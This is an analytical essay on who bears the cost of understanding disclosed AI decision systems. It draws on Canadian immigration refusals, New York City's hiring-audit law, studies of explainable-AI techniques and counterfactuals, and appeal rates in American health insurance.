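# Who Bears the Cost of Understanding a Disclosed AI System

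## Who discloses, who reads and what reading costs

Governments, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, score people and help write decisions. Many now disclose this, some because the law requires it and others by choice. A disclosed AI system is one whose developer or user has published or handed over information about the system as a whole or about a single decision. Disclosure is meant to let people check decisions and challenge the wrong ones. That only works if someone reads the information, relates it to the case and reaches a sound view on whether to act, which takes time, money and skill.

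### One refusal letter

In February 2026 Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working as a postdoctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, received a letter refusing her permanent residence. The immigration department said her job duties did not match the work experience she was claiming, and listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. Adé, who holds a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, had neither done such work nor described it in her application. A disclaimer in the letter said that the department had used generative AI (software that writes text) in reviewing the application, and that a human officer had verified the output. The Canadian lawyer Deidre Powell recounts the case in *When AI gets it wrong* (2026), drawing on the *Toronto Star*'s reporting. Adé's own lawyer wondered how any human being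 could have read that description and believed it matched his client. He asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file.

Someone who receives such a letter can find plenty of further information. The department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), published its first AI strategy that same month. When asked about transparency, it points to the strategy, to its algorithmic impact assessments (questionnaires in which a department rates the risks of its own system) and to a public register of federal AI systems, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. None of this shows what happened to Adé's file, and some of it makes the case more puzzling. In IRCC's *AI and automation for immigration decisions*, a briefing note for Parliament, officials state that no automated system can refuse an application or recommend refusal, and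 that the department does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT in support of decisions on applications. IRCC may distinguish between summarising a file and supporting a decision, but an applicant cannot tell whether it does.

She would also come across Chinook, which helps officers review information, organise files and prepare reasons (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes that IRCC maintains Chinook is an Excel-based tool and not AI. A separate system triages applications for temporary visas. So a reader who starts from one sentence about generative AI has three tools to tell apart, and must guess which of them was used in her case.

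### What each party can see

The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it to make or inform decisions about people. They can be separate, as when a bank buys scoring software, or the same. IRCC appears to be both for the temporary visa triage system, since it chooses the type of model as well as using it. The system sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, while officers make all refusals.

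The developers of a system like this know a good deal about it. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visa model and identified it as a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests on the data in an application. Refusals are a small share of past cases, so the developers had adjusted the training sample to compensate. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain. But Das and colleagues found little detail in the published impact assessment on which features the model uses or how it assigns an application to a tier.

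The deployer's own staff also have only partial knowledge of the system. According to the impact assessment, officers do not learn the triage rules or receive the system's analysis, which should keep their judgement independent. It also means that the officer who signs a refusal could not explain the triage even if the applicant asked. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer quoted by New Canadian Media, doubts that officers' judgement is independent. She thinks officers handling a file flagged as high-risk tend to look for reasons to refuse it. But she has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases, so the files she can get are poor evidence for or against her view.

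In Australia the arrangement is nearly the reverse. Since November 2025 an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has set the level of government-funded home care for older people. The assessor who visits the person works for the deployer and is best placed to notice a mistake. The assessor sees the result but cannot change it, as Lauren Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

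The *affected person* is the one the decision is about, and she is assumed to have no legal or technical training. She has the letter, a copy of what she submitted, and her knowledge of her own life. That was enough for Adé to see that something had gone wrong, because the department had attributed to her a job she never held. Most refusals offer less to check. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit user whose friend had applied for a visa to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours and, he reported, 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. The officer was not satisfied that he would leave, on the grounds that his "assets and financial situation are insufficient" for the purpose of travel. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Nobody on the forum could know, because the letter contained no threshold to compare the figure with.

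A refused applicant may not know whom to ask about the decision. Kerry Thornhill's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (Contestability, 2026) examines an Italian case in which a customer was refused a Deutsche Bank loan after applying through the post office, Poste Italiane. According to the bank, Poste tells applicants only the final outcome, and the creditworthiness analysis stays between the two companies. The data protection authority fined both because neither company's privacy notice named the other as a recipient of the customer's data. It did not find that the decision was automated, but the same division of roles can arise wherever one firm passes on another's automated score.

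A *reviewer* is anyone with the power to confirm, change or send back the decision, such as a senior official, a tribunal or a court. Reviewers can often see more than the affected person can. Canada's Federal Court can request the complete reasons for an immigration refusal and check whether Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) removed anything from the version it sent to the applicant. But courts continue to uphold IRCC's use of processing tools where a human officer remains responsible for the final decision, according to an analysis in Law360 Canada. Reviewers examine the refusal and mostly don't see how the application was sorted beforehand. Applicants have no formal way to challenge the triage classification itself, the lawyer Yameena Ansari told New Canadian Media.

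### Three kinds of disclosure

**About the system.** Public registers, impact assessments, audit summaries and the technical reports that AI companies publish about their models describe a tool in general. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025) announced a register that covers more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in daily use. A second version, incorporating user feedback, is due by the end of 2026 under the *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (Government of Canada). This material is most useful to people who compare systems or look for patterns. An applicant can learn from it that a tool exists and what its owner believes about the risks, but not what the tool did with her file. The impact assessment for visa triage has 65 questions about risk, and only nine of them call for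 a long written answer. IRCC describes in it tests for bias and logs of overridden results, and repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public.

**Disclosure about the decision** is the notice that tells a person the outcome, with whatever reasons and rights the deployer includes. IRCC used to send applicants a fairly standard letter. It now attaches the officer's own decision note to most refusals, according to the Government of Canada's *Explaining application refusals*. The practice began in July 2025 for temporary residents and in May 2026 for permanent ones, three months too late for Adé. Decision notes are much closer to what an affected person needs than any register, but the deployer writes them and may remove portions to protect sensitive information. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that the central weakness of explanations is that the organisation selects their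 content. It proposes giving affected people a right to rerun a decision with altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without access to the inside of the model.

**On request.** Data protection law gives people access to information about themselves, and freedom of information law gives access to government records more widely. Here the reader chooses what to ask for, and has to know that asking is possible. The volumes in Canada are very large. IRCC received 184,587 access requests in 2022–23, or 78% of all those made to the federal government, most of them from people trying to learn about an immigration application, as Information Commissioner of Canada's *Access at issue* (2024) documents. By 2024–25 the number had fallen to 168,987, and IRCC's *2024-2025 Annual Report on the Access to Information Act* contains a breakdown of who asked and what they got:

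- Businesses, mainly immigration lawyers and consultants, sent 51.9% of the requests. Members of the public sent 34.8%.
- IRCC closed 71.5% within 30 days, but 12% took more than a year.
- It released the records in full in 31% of cases and in part in 59%.

Powell warns that the time for seeking judicial review is short, so an applicant whose request falls into the slow 12% will probably have to decide without the records whether to go to court.

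Deployers can also be slow or unwilling to disclose information. The European Data Protection Board's *Customers can access their data contained in telephone order recordings* describes an Italian fraud victim who asked his bank, BBVA, for recordings of his customer service calls so that he could contest a transfer of about 10,000 euros. He got no satisfactory answer and had to complain to the regulator, which fined the bank. The case did not involve AI, but the same law covers requests for the inputs to an automated decision.

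Freedom of information requests sometimes reveal what a deployer has not volunteered. The Australian Department of Health (2026) released emails about the aged care tool that include a set of points on "override". In them, officials explain that delegates decide each person's classification and must use the criteria and methods that the rules prescribe. Because a human formally makes the decision, a family that reads only the formal position would reasonably conclude that the assessor could have decided otherwise. The bill now before the Australian Senate would require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, so people would not have to search for that information.

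### The cost of understanding

The cost of understanding is the time, money and effort it takes to get from disclosed information to a correct view of what happened and whether to act. It is one of the costs that public administration researchers call administrative burden. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide that burden into three parts, and Adé's letter contains an example of each.

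*Learning costs*, as Moynihan and colleagues describe them, include the effort of finding out that a public service exists and whether one is eligible for it. For someone who receives a refusal, they include working out what the disclaimer about generative AI means and whether the false job duties came from the software or the officer, and learning that reconsideration and judicial review are separate processes with their own rules.

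*Compliance costs* are the costs of doing what a procedure requires, such as filling in forms and supplying documents. In Adé's case, a lawyer had to compare the letter with the employment documents in the application and prepare a request for reconsideration. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, also include keeping track of deadlines and follow-ups.

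*Psychological costs* are stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. An official letter had described a stranger's career instead of Adé's, and her residence in Canada depended on getting it corrected. The strain can also change what people do. Das and colleagues quote a pregnant Reddit user who wanted her parents with her for the birth. IRCC had refused their first visa applications, and she had reapplied. She could not decide whether to try at once for another type, the super visa, or wait until the next year, because she worried that another refusal could affect future chances.

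The cost of understanding is mostly a learning cost, but it includes some of the other two. It covers the paperwork of requesting one's file, because people do that in order to understand, but not drafting the court application after deciding to go ahead. The framework was built for dealings with government and is not specific to AI. It also applies to a bank or an employer with little change, because a rejected borrower faces the same tasks.

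The word "correct" matters in the definition because unverified answers are easy to find. Applicants on Reddit tell one another to show proof of property, bring a letter from an employer granting leave, and avoid any hint of wanting to settle in Canada. This advice may be good, but it is inferred from other people's outcomes, and nearly all of it is about how to do better next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) calls that aim recourse and distinguishes it from contesting, which means getting a decision reviewed because it was wrong. People who cannot tell whether a refusal was a mistake do not know which of the two to pursue. The correct view may also be that the refusal was right and there is nothing to challenge, and reaching that view takes just as much work.

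Small burdens of this sort have measurable effects. In surveys of people entitled to the Earned Income Tax Credit, a large American benefit for low-paid workers, 43% had not heard of it and 33% wrongly believed they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority increased claims, and simple reminders worked better than complicated ones. Moynihan and colleagues, who report these findings, also stress that burdens often serve legitimate purposes. For instance, an agency has to establish who is eligible, and some of that work will fall on applicants.

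Disclosure gives people information but leaves them the work of interpreting it. The economist Herbert Simon, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), wrote that "most of the cost of information is the cost incurred by the recipient." Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, argue that transparency exists only when information is available, understandable and sufficient for a particular audience and purpose, so one document can be transparent to an auditor and opaque to an applicant. They trace opacity to secrecy, to readers' lack of technical skill, and to models too complex even for experts. Publishing more addresses only the secrecy, and it can add to the work of understanding. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines explanations that tell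 a person which changed facts would have changed the result. It finds that making them good enough to support a challenge takes more background knowledge and more help from case workers, which raises costs.

Someone therefore has to do the reading, and who does it is partly a choice. Moynihan and colleagues argue that the division of burden between the state and the individual is often a deliberate political decision, though one that seldom gets much public debate. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that burdens are a key source of unequal access to public services. The division can shift, as it did when IRCC tried sending decision notes with some temporary visa refusals. Access requests from the first test group fell by 57%, by the department's own count. The department had to prepare its staff,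 and 744 participants went through training sessions on decision notes in 2024–25, so part of the work moved from applicants and their lawyers to the deployer.

The affected person can spend hours understanding a disclosed AI system or pay a lawyer to help. The deployer or developer can take on the work by explaining and checking more before a letter goes out, and the public can pay for courts, ombudsmen and legal aid. The question is who should do or pay for each part of the work.

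## What it takes for a disclosure to be understood

A government or company usually counts as transparent once it has released information about its AI system. The affected person needs a good deal more than that. Five conditions have to hold before a disclosure helps her in a dispute, and a disclosure can meet one and fail the next:

- *Published*: the developer or deployer has released the information or sent it to her.
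- *Found*: someone who needs the information can locate it and recognise what it is.
- *Read*: someone goes through it closely enough to notice what is missing or wrong.
- *Understood*: the reader comes away with a correct view of what the system did. Feeling that one has understood is a different thing.
- *Usable for a challenge*: the information supplies a ground of challenge, meaning a reason that a reviewer is bound to take seriously, such as a false input or a misapplied rule.

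The order of this list is loose. Adé could use her refusal letter without understanding anything about the software behind it, because the letter gave a false account of her own career. Still, most disclosures fail somewhere on the list, and the early failures are unusually well documented in New York City.

### Published

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers treat a ratio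 under 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. After an hour's training, they searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The results are similar for the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City (14 reports and 12 notices). The sample leans towards professional jobs because it consists largely of firms that hire Cornell graduates. The students sent no applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

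Nobody outside the firms can know whether the 95% of employers with no published audit report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, so two firms could use the same model and only one would have to publish an audit. A missing report might mean that the firm has no such tool, has never heard of the law, thinks its tool falls outside it, is still looking for an auditor, or has an unflattering audit that it hasn't published. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers on their behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

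The published audits may be skewed toward good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that mark. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Firms have some reason to withhold an audit, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single violation, and a discrimination suit based on their own published figures could cost more. The study cannot prove that firms withheld bad results, but the figures look much as they would if firms had.

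New York City's disclosures about its own AI tools have a similar weakness. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found in a separate 2026 review that the city depends on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

### Found

Employers that did publish put the documents in website footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus or downloadable PDFs. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, and they often ran out of time. They also had trouble telling these documents apart from privacy notices, financial audits, diversity statements and reports on pay. Of the documents they thought might be audit reports, 31% were. Some of the "notices" they collected were statements that the company did not use automated tools. The emails from Consumer Reports later turned up two audit reports that the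 students had not found.

Someone applying for 20 jobs who searched this thoroughly would spend ten hours and, at the rate the study observed, find about one report. Few people will do that while looking for work. A job seeker who does find a report can do little with it except apply elsewhere, because an employer has no duty to offer a human alternative unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

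A job applicant could complain to the city, if she can find out how. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department's website also had no explicit instructions for making these complaints. The low number of complaints the city received is therefore poor evidence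 that employers were behaving well.

### Read

The department reviewed the audit reports of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same reports and found at least 17 potential problems, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody has ruled on those 17, and the department denies that non-compliance is widespread and cites limited resources. But it had skipped its own enforcement workbook and had not consulted the city's technology office, though it could have, so the most likely explanation for the gap between the two reviews is that the department read the reports superficially.

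The department took those 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union rather than finding them itself. It has since agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and more help from the technology office. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of spotting violations without a complaint, or to investigate the 17 potential problems fully. The department will therefore still depend largely on members of the public to read the disclosures, notice problems and report them.

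Few job seekers seem likely to read these reports. The law follows the model of privacy policies, in which a company discloses its practices and individuals read and choose. A 2008 study by McDonald and Cranor, cited in *Null Compliance*, found that reading privacy policies would take each person hundreds of hours a year. Neither the student search nor the Comptroller's audit counted how many real job seekers had opened a report, so that number is unknown.

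There is a reasonable argument that the public need not read such documents. Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes whether a model is fit for use from whether a single decision was right. It argues that judging a whole model takes statistical training, so experts should do the testing and auditing, and everyone else is entitled to assurance that they have done it properly, much as laypeople rely on science. On this view, an audit report that no job seeker reads can still protect job seekers if someone competent reads it. New York had given that role to a department that, according to the Comptroller's evidence, performed it badly.

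The argument does not apply to individual decisions. In those cases, the affected person has to spot the mistake, and she knows facts that no auditor has. She therefore needs to understand the disclosure when she reads it.

### Understood

The New York reports would have helped her very little. Several employers had posted their vendor's audit, so only 13 of the 18 reports were distinct. Most were PDFs with tables of selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios. The researchers judged that none explained enough to guide a job seeker. Only three of the notices to candidates mentioned what kinds of data the tool used. A woman who reads that the impact ratio for women is 0.83 learns something about thousands of other applicants, but not whether the tool misread her own CV.

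Explanations of single decisions ought to do better, and the field of explainable AI has produced many techniques for generating them, but researchers have tested relatively few of these on people. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys that measured this. Keane and colleagues (2021) found that only 21% of techniques for contrastive explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, had been tested in an experiment with human subjects. Nauta and colleagues (2023) put the figure for the whole field at 20%.

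Where tests exist, their value depends largely on what the researchers measured. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 79 user studies from 2019 to 2024. Many asked participants to rate how understandable or trustworthy an explanation seemed. Others had participants make decisions with the help of the explanation and recorded their accuracy, errors and time, or tested them before and after they saw it. Only the second approach helps show whether a reader has understood correctly. Suppose a bank shows a refused applicant a tidy chart in which "existing debts" is the longest bar. She may rate it as very clear and still be wrong about whether paying off half the debt would have changed the result. If she is deciding whether to challenge the refusal, a confident misunderstanding can be worse than knowing that she doesn't understand, since it may lead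 her to make a hopeless appeal or give up a good one.

Of the 79 studies in the review, 33 used laypeople or other non-experts, 29 used specialists such as radiologists or fraud analysts, and 17 used both. Only one reported including anyone with a visual impairment. The two most common techniques, SHAP and LIME, usually present their results as charts, which screen readers handle poorly. Peixoto and colleagues then built their own trial system with advice from people with sight loss. Their preliminary finding is that people who could not see the explanations understood simplified ones better than detailed ones.

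*The explanation dialogues* comes closest to the situation of a refused borrower, although its participants were experts in law. The researchers trained a credit model on German loan data and had it refuse two imaginary customers, one who was a genuine risk and one whom the model had misjudged. Nine legal specialists in data protection and automated decisions then filled in a questionnaire from the position of the bank's in-house legal adviser, and the researchers also held six interviews of about half an hour. Everyone saw a general chart of which factors the model weighs most, and two of three kinds of explanation for the individual customer:

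- a SHAP chart, which gives each of the customer's details a share in pushing the score up or down;
- counterfactuals, which describe similar customers with the opposite result;
- a pair of if-then rules, one for the refusal and one for approval.

The general chart did worst. The specialists said it lacked information on the data behind the model, the percentage at which the bank regards a customer as high-risk, and the weight of each factor in this customer's case. One could not see how to build a coherent argument from it. The specialists preferred the explanations of the individual decision, but found the SHAP chart confusing, and several asked for plain written text instead. Opinions on the rules ranged from hardly helpful to fairly intelligible. Counterfactuals did somewhat better, because a customer can use them to check whether the bank holds the right details about her. A small majority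 thought the customer could use a counterfactual to contest a refusal. But most judged counterfactuals unclear to an average consumer and inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

The study had only nine participants, and its questionnaire recorded how well they believed they understood without testing them. It is therefore good evidence about what a lawyer finds missing, but it cannot show how often a bank's customers would draw the wrong conclusion. It does make it hard to blame customers for misunderstanding, since one interviewee who struggled with the material protested, "but I am a lawyer". The specialists' answers also barely changed between the customer the model had assessed correctly and the one it had assessed wrongly. If the explanations had exposed the mistake, one would expect at least some of the answers to differ.

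One of the specialists remarked that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Anyone can send a complaint, but even an accurate and clear explanation may not help a customer include anything the bank must answer. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) imagines an applicant who is told that her age, 55, contributed 40% towards a rejection. She learns something about how the model works, but not whether the bank was entitled to use her age like that. He argues that technical explanations let lenders comply on paper, and that people need a justification, meaning reasons that would hold up under the legal and social rules that govern lending. He draws on legal analysis and his experience of building such systems, and has not tested with borrowers which of the two kinds of statement they can use.

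### Usable for a challenge

Counterfactual explanations are arguably the most usable type. Anyone can follow a sentence like "Had your income been 5,000 dollars higher, we would have approved the loan." A program can produce one with little computation by changing the inputs until the decision changes, without examining the model's internals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced the idea to the field in 2017 and expected it to help people contest decisions as well as get better results next time.

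*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, argues that an explanation of an AI decision is mostly not enough to contest it, and offers proofs. The paper starts from the lender's aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying from details such as income and debts, and lends to those above a threshold it has chosen. A refusal is wrong by the bank's own standards if the applicant would in fact have repaid, or if her true details, properly assessed, put her above the threshold and the bank refused her because its model or records were faulty. Proof of either ought to change the bank's mind without a court, which matters because most such disputes never reach one.

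Their loan example uses a set of 1,000 German credit records. The researchers trained a decision tree on 800 of them, looked at the applicants it refused, and picked the one for whom the smallest change would have reversed the answer. She had asked to borrow 1,344. Had she asked for 1,382, the model would have approved the loan. Here is how far that gets her:

1. She has a rule of thumb that two nearly identical applications should get the same answer. She has another that asking for more money should not make approval easier. The explanation conflicts with both.
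2. Suppose both rules are sound in this case. Then the model has made a mistake about at least one of the two applications.
3. Nothing in the explanation shows which. The model may have been wrong to refuse 1,344, or wrong to accept 1,382.
4. If it was wrong to accept 1,382, a corrected model would refuse both, and she would be where she started.

So she has shown that there is an error close to her case, but not that there is one in it. The bank can acknowledge the error and still let the refusal stand. Her finding is unsurprising, since nearly every predictive model is wrong about someone similar to any given person.

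A simplified example, adapted slightly from a model in the paper, illustrates this. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the bank lends when it estimates that chance to be above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the chance as twice the score up to a score of 0.5, after which the estimate falls back towards zero. The bank therefore approves people who score between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant who scores 0.2 is refused and told, truthfully, that she would have been approved at 0.26. She has found a real fault, because nobody with a 26% chance of repaying should get this loan, but her own refusal was correct.

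All this assumes that the rules of thumb are sound, and often they are not. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently even if they are otherwise alike. A very high income can go with irregular self-employment, and so with more risk. Other standard techniques do no better. LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a simple weighted sum, supports an even weaker conclusion, that the model's probabilities are inaccurate somewhere near that case, though every decision nearby may be right.

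Freiesleben and colleagues then set out three kinds of evidence that would oblige a decision-maker to think again.

The bank's records may contain wrong details, such as an outdated job, a duplicated debt, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the applicant can prove the true facts, and the model approves her once someone enters them, her challenge succeeds. The bank could defend the refusal only by saying that its own model is unreliable. To make this challenge, she needs to see the data the bank used and try the model with corrected values. Adé's complaint was of this kind, and she was lucky that the letter included the false details.

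*Disagreement between equally good models.* Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers at the start, and a different choice can produce a model that performs just as well overall but decides some individual cases differently. Suppose the bank trained 100 such models and 30 of them would have approved her. Then 30% of the models are wrong about her if she should be refused, and 70% are wrong if she should be approved, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. The researchers think that banks should report this figure. It gives her a weaker case than a wrong record would, because 70 of the models still agree with the refusal. Her case would be strongest near an even split, where the result depended on little more than which model the bank happened to train.

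People affected by a decision may have facts that the model never considered. For example, a school's detection software might flag a student for cheating, and she might respond with her handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. The software may have drawn the best possible conclusion from the text alone, but the school now has more evidence. The paper includes a proof that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average with extra evidence than without it. In practice, no model is available to calculate how much the notes should count, so the student has to make that argument and the school has to listen.

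A standard explanation provides none of the three. They require the deployer to give access to records, provide a means of querying the model, train extra models, and have staff consider what people send in. The researchers accept this, and reply that if an organisation cannot support challenges to a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision. They also assume that the bank wants to lend to everyone who would repay. They leave open what happens when the two sides' interests diverge, for example who would then supply the evidence.

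Huang and Grote start from that adversarial case but reach a milder verdict on counterfactuals, partly because they ask less of a challenge. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and settle for the second. By that standard, the borrower with her 1,344 has a decent case. She cannot prove that the refusal was wrong, but the model would have approved a larger loan to her, which is a good reason for a human to look at the file. Even this depends on a reviewer being required to respond to her letter.

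They also argue that a counterfactual can sometimes be enough by itself. If an employer's model would have offered a candidate an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he doesn't need a theory of the model's accuracy. He can demand that the employer revoke the decision, whether or not race was the main reason for it. But he may not learn this, because any rejection has many true counterfactuals, and an employer that chooses which to disclose can tell him instead that one more internship would have got him the interview.

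The employer also cannot simply disclose them all. A candidate might not have succeeded as a man or as a white person, but might have succeeded as a white man. Even if each protected characteristic has only two values, three characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Often the counterfactual is one part of an argument that also requires other knowledge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Knowing that a better score would have got him an interview was a start. He also had to show that his illness explained the score and did not affect his work, which he could do because he had reports from earlier jobs. Someone else with the same score and explanation might have no such reports. In another of their examples, Yaojun, a vegan, learns from a hospital's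 model that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue and would not be if he ate meat. The model has picked up a real pattern, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. To object, he has to know about diet, anaemia and his own disease, and connect them.

In the simplest cases, a counterfactual is just a roundabout way to find an error. Suppose Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debts wrongly. She might discover this if the bank happens to tell her the debt-to-income ratio at which it would have approved her, and she then works out that hers is already lower. It would be quicker for the bank to show her the figures on file and ask whether they are right.

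The best reply in favour of counterfactuals is to let the affected person choose the questions. Huang and Grote propose letting her put a limited number of her own "what if" cases to the model, as *Beyond Explanation* also suggests. Behm could then test his personality score and his race separately, and the employer could no longer select the answer that suited it. The number has to be limited because someone with enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. People may waste their few queries, since they often do not know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with a headache who cannot think of anything relevant until a doctor asks the right question. They would therefore provide case workers who have legal, statistical and subject knowledge to help people decide what to ask.

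The proposal applies to fully automated decisions. Where an official makes the final choice, as with Canadian visas, a query would show what the model would have recommended but would not explain the official's reasoning. Huang and Grote accept that case workers would add to the cost but do not say how much would be too much. They argue that cheaper alternatives, such as having independent institutions certify models as safe, give people no part in correcting decisions about their own lives.

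## When contesting a decision is worth the effort

A person with a usable ground of challenge still has to decide whether to use it. Contesting takes hours that she could spend on something else, and the prize may be small. It is worth her while only if

*p* × *B* > *L* + *C* + *S*

where *p* is her chance of success, *B* is what winning is worth to her, and *L*, *C* and *S* are the learning, compliance and psychological costs. If the left side is smaller, she is better off accepting the decision, even a wrong one.

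### A €600 refusal

In an invented case, an agency turns down a €600 claim, and the claimant has an even chance of getting the refusal reversed. She needs six hours to work out what happened and four hours for the paperwork. She values her time at €20 an hour and would pay €150 to avoid the strain. Her expected gain is €300. Her costs are €120 for learning, €80 for paperwork and €150 for strain, a total of €350, so she gives up.

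If a clearer notice lets her work out what happened in one hour, the cost falls to €250 and she appeals, although her case is no stronger than before. She needs about a 58% chance of winning to make the appeal worthwhile with the unclear notice, and about 42% with the clear one. The five extra hours therefore deter anyone in her position whose chance is between those figures.

Even with a clear notice, very small claims are not worth contesting. Had the agency refused her €200, even a certain win would not have covered the €250 cost. A lawyer could do the learning for her, but the fee would probably use up whatever she won unless the other side had to pay it.

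The calculation also includes only her own €600, even though her challenge might expose a fault that has cost hundreds of other claimants money.

### Guessing the odds

A claimant acts on the chance of success she believes she has, which may be far from the real one. If her real chance is 80% but she believes it is 30%, she will value the appeal at €180, less than the €350 it costs, and drop it even though it was worth €480 to her. If her real chance is 10% but she believes it is 70%, she will spend €350 on an appeal worth €60.

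People who do not understand a decision are likely to misjudge whether to contest it. The chance of success depends mostly on whether the decision contains an error, and they can only find that out by understanding what happened. They therefore have to do much of the work of understanding the decision before they know whether that work was worthwhile. Until then, they have little to go on except how the letter looks and other people's stories.

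The €600 example assumed that reading left her chance at 50%, but reading should often tell her more than that. Suppose that half of the people in her position have a 90% chance and half have 10%, and that reading the file tells her which group she is in. If the strain begins only when she appeals, someone in the strong group can expect to gain €310 by appealing, and someone in the weak group stops. Before she starts, reading is worth €135 on average if it takes one hour and €35 if it takes six. But she would have to know in advance that the file would tell her which group she is in, and a SHAP chart or a table of impact ratios usually would not.

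People who have been refused seem pessimistic about appealing. The Commonwealth Fund surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults in 2025 for *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, and 21% said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a relative. Only about half of those had appealed. Many of the others thought it would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. Whether their pessimism was justified depends a lot on the kind of insurance.

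### Appeals in American health insurance

The figures that American health insurers have to publish on refusals and appeals are the best large-scale evidence on how often people contest decisions. They combine decisions made by staff, simple rule-based software and predictive models, with no breakdown. A bill before Congress would require some insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of technology such as AI. For now, the figures are evidence about how people respond to refusals in general.

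The fullest data cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now insure more than half of the people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for those over 65. These plans often require *prior authorisation*, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an annual analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

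The figures are very different on the Marketplaces, where people without cover from an employer or the government buy insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers claims for treatment patients had already received. Insurers on the federal site denied about 85 million such claims from in-network providers. Customers appealed roughly 263,000 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered.

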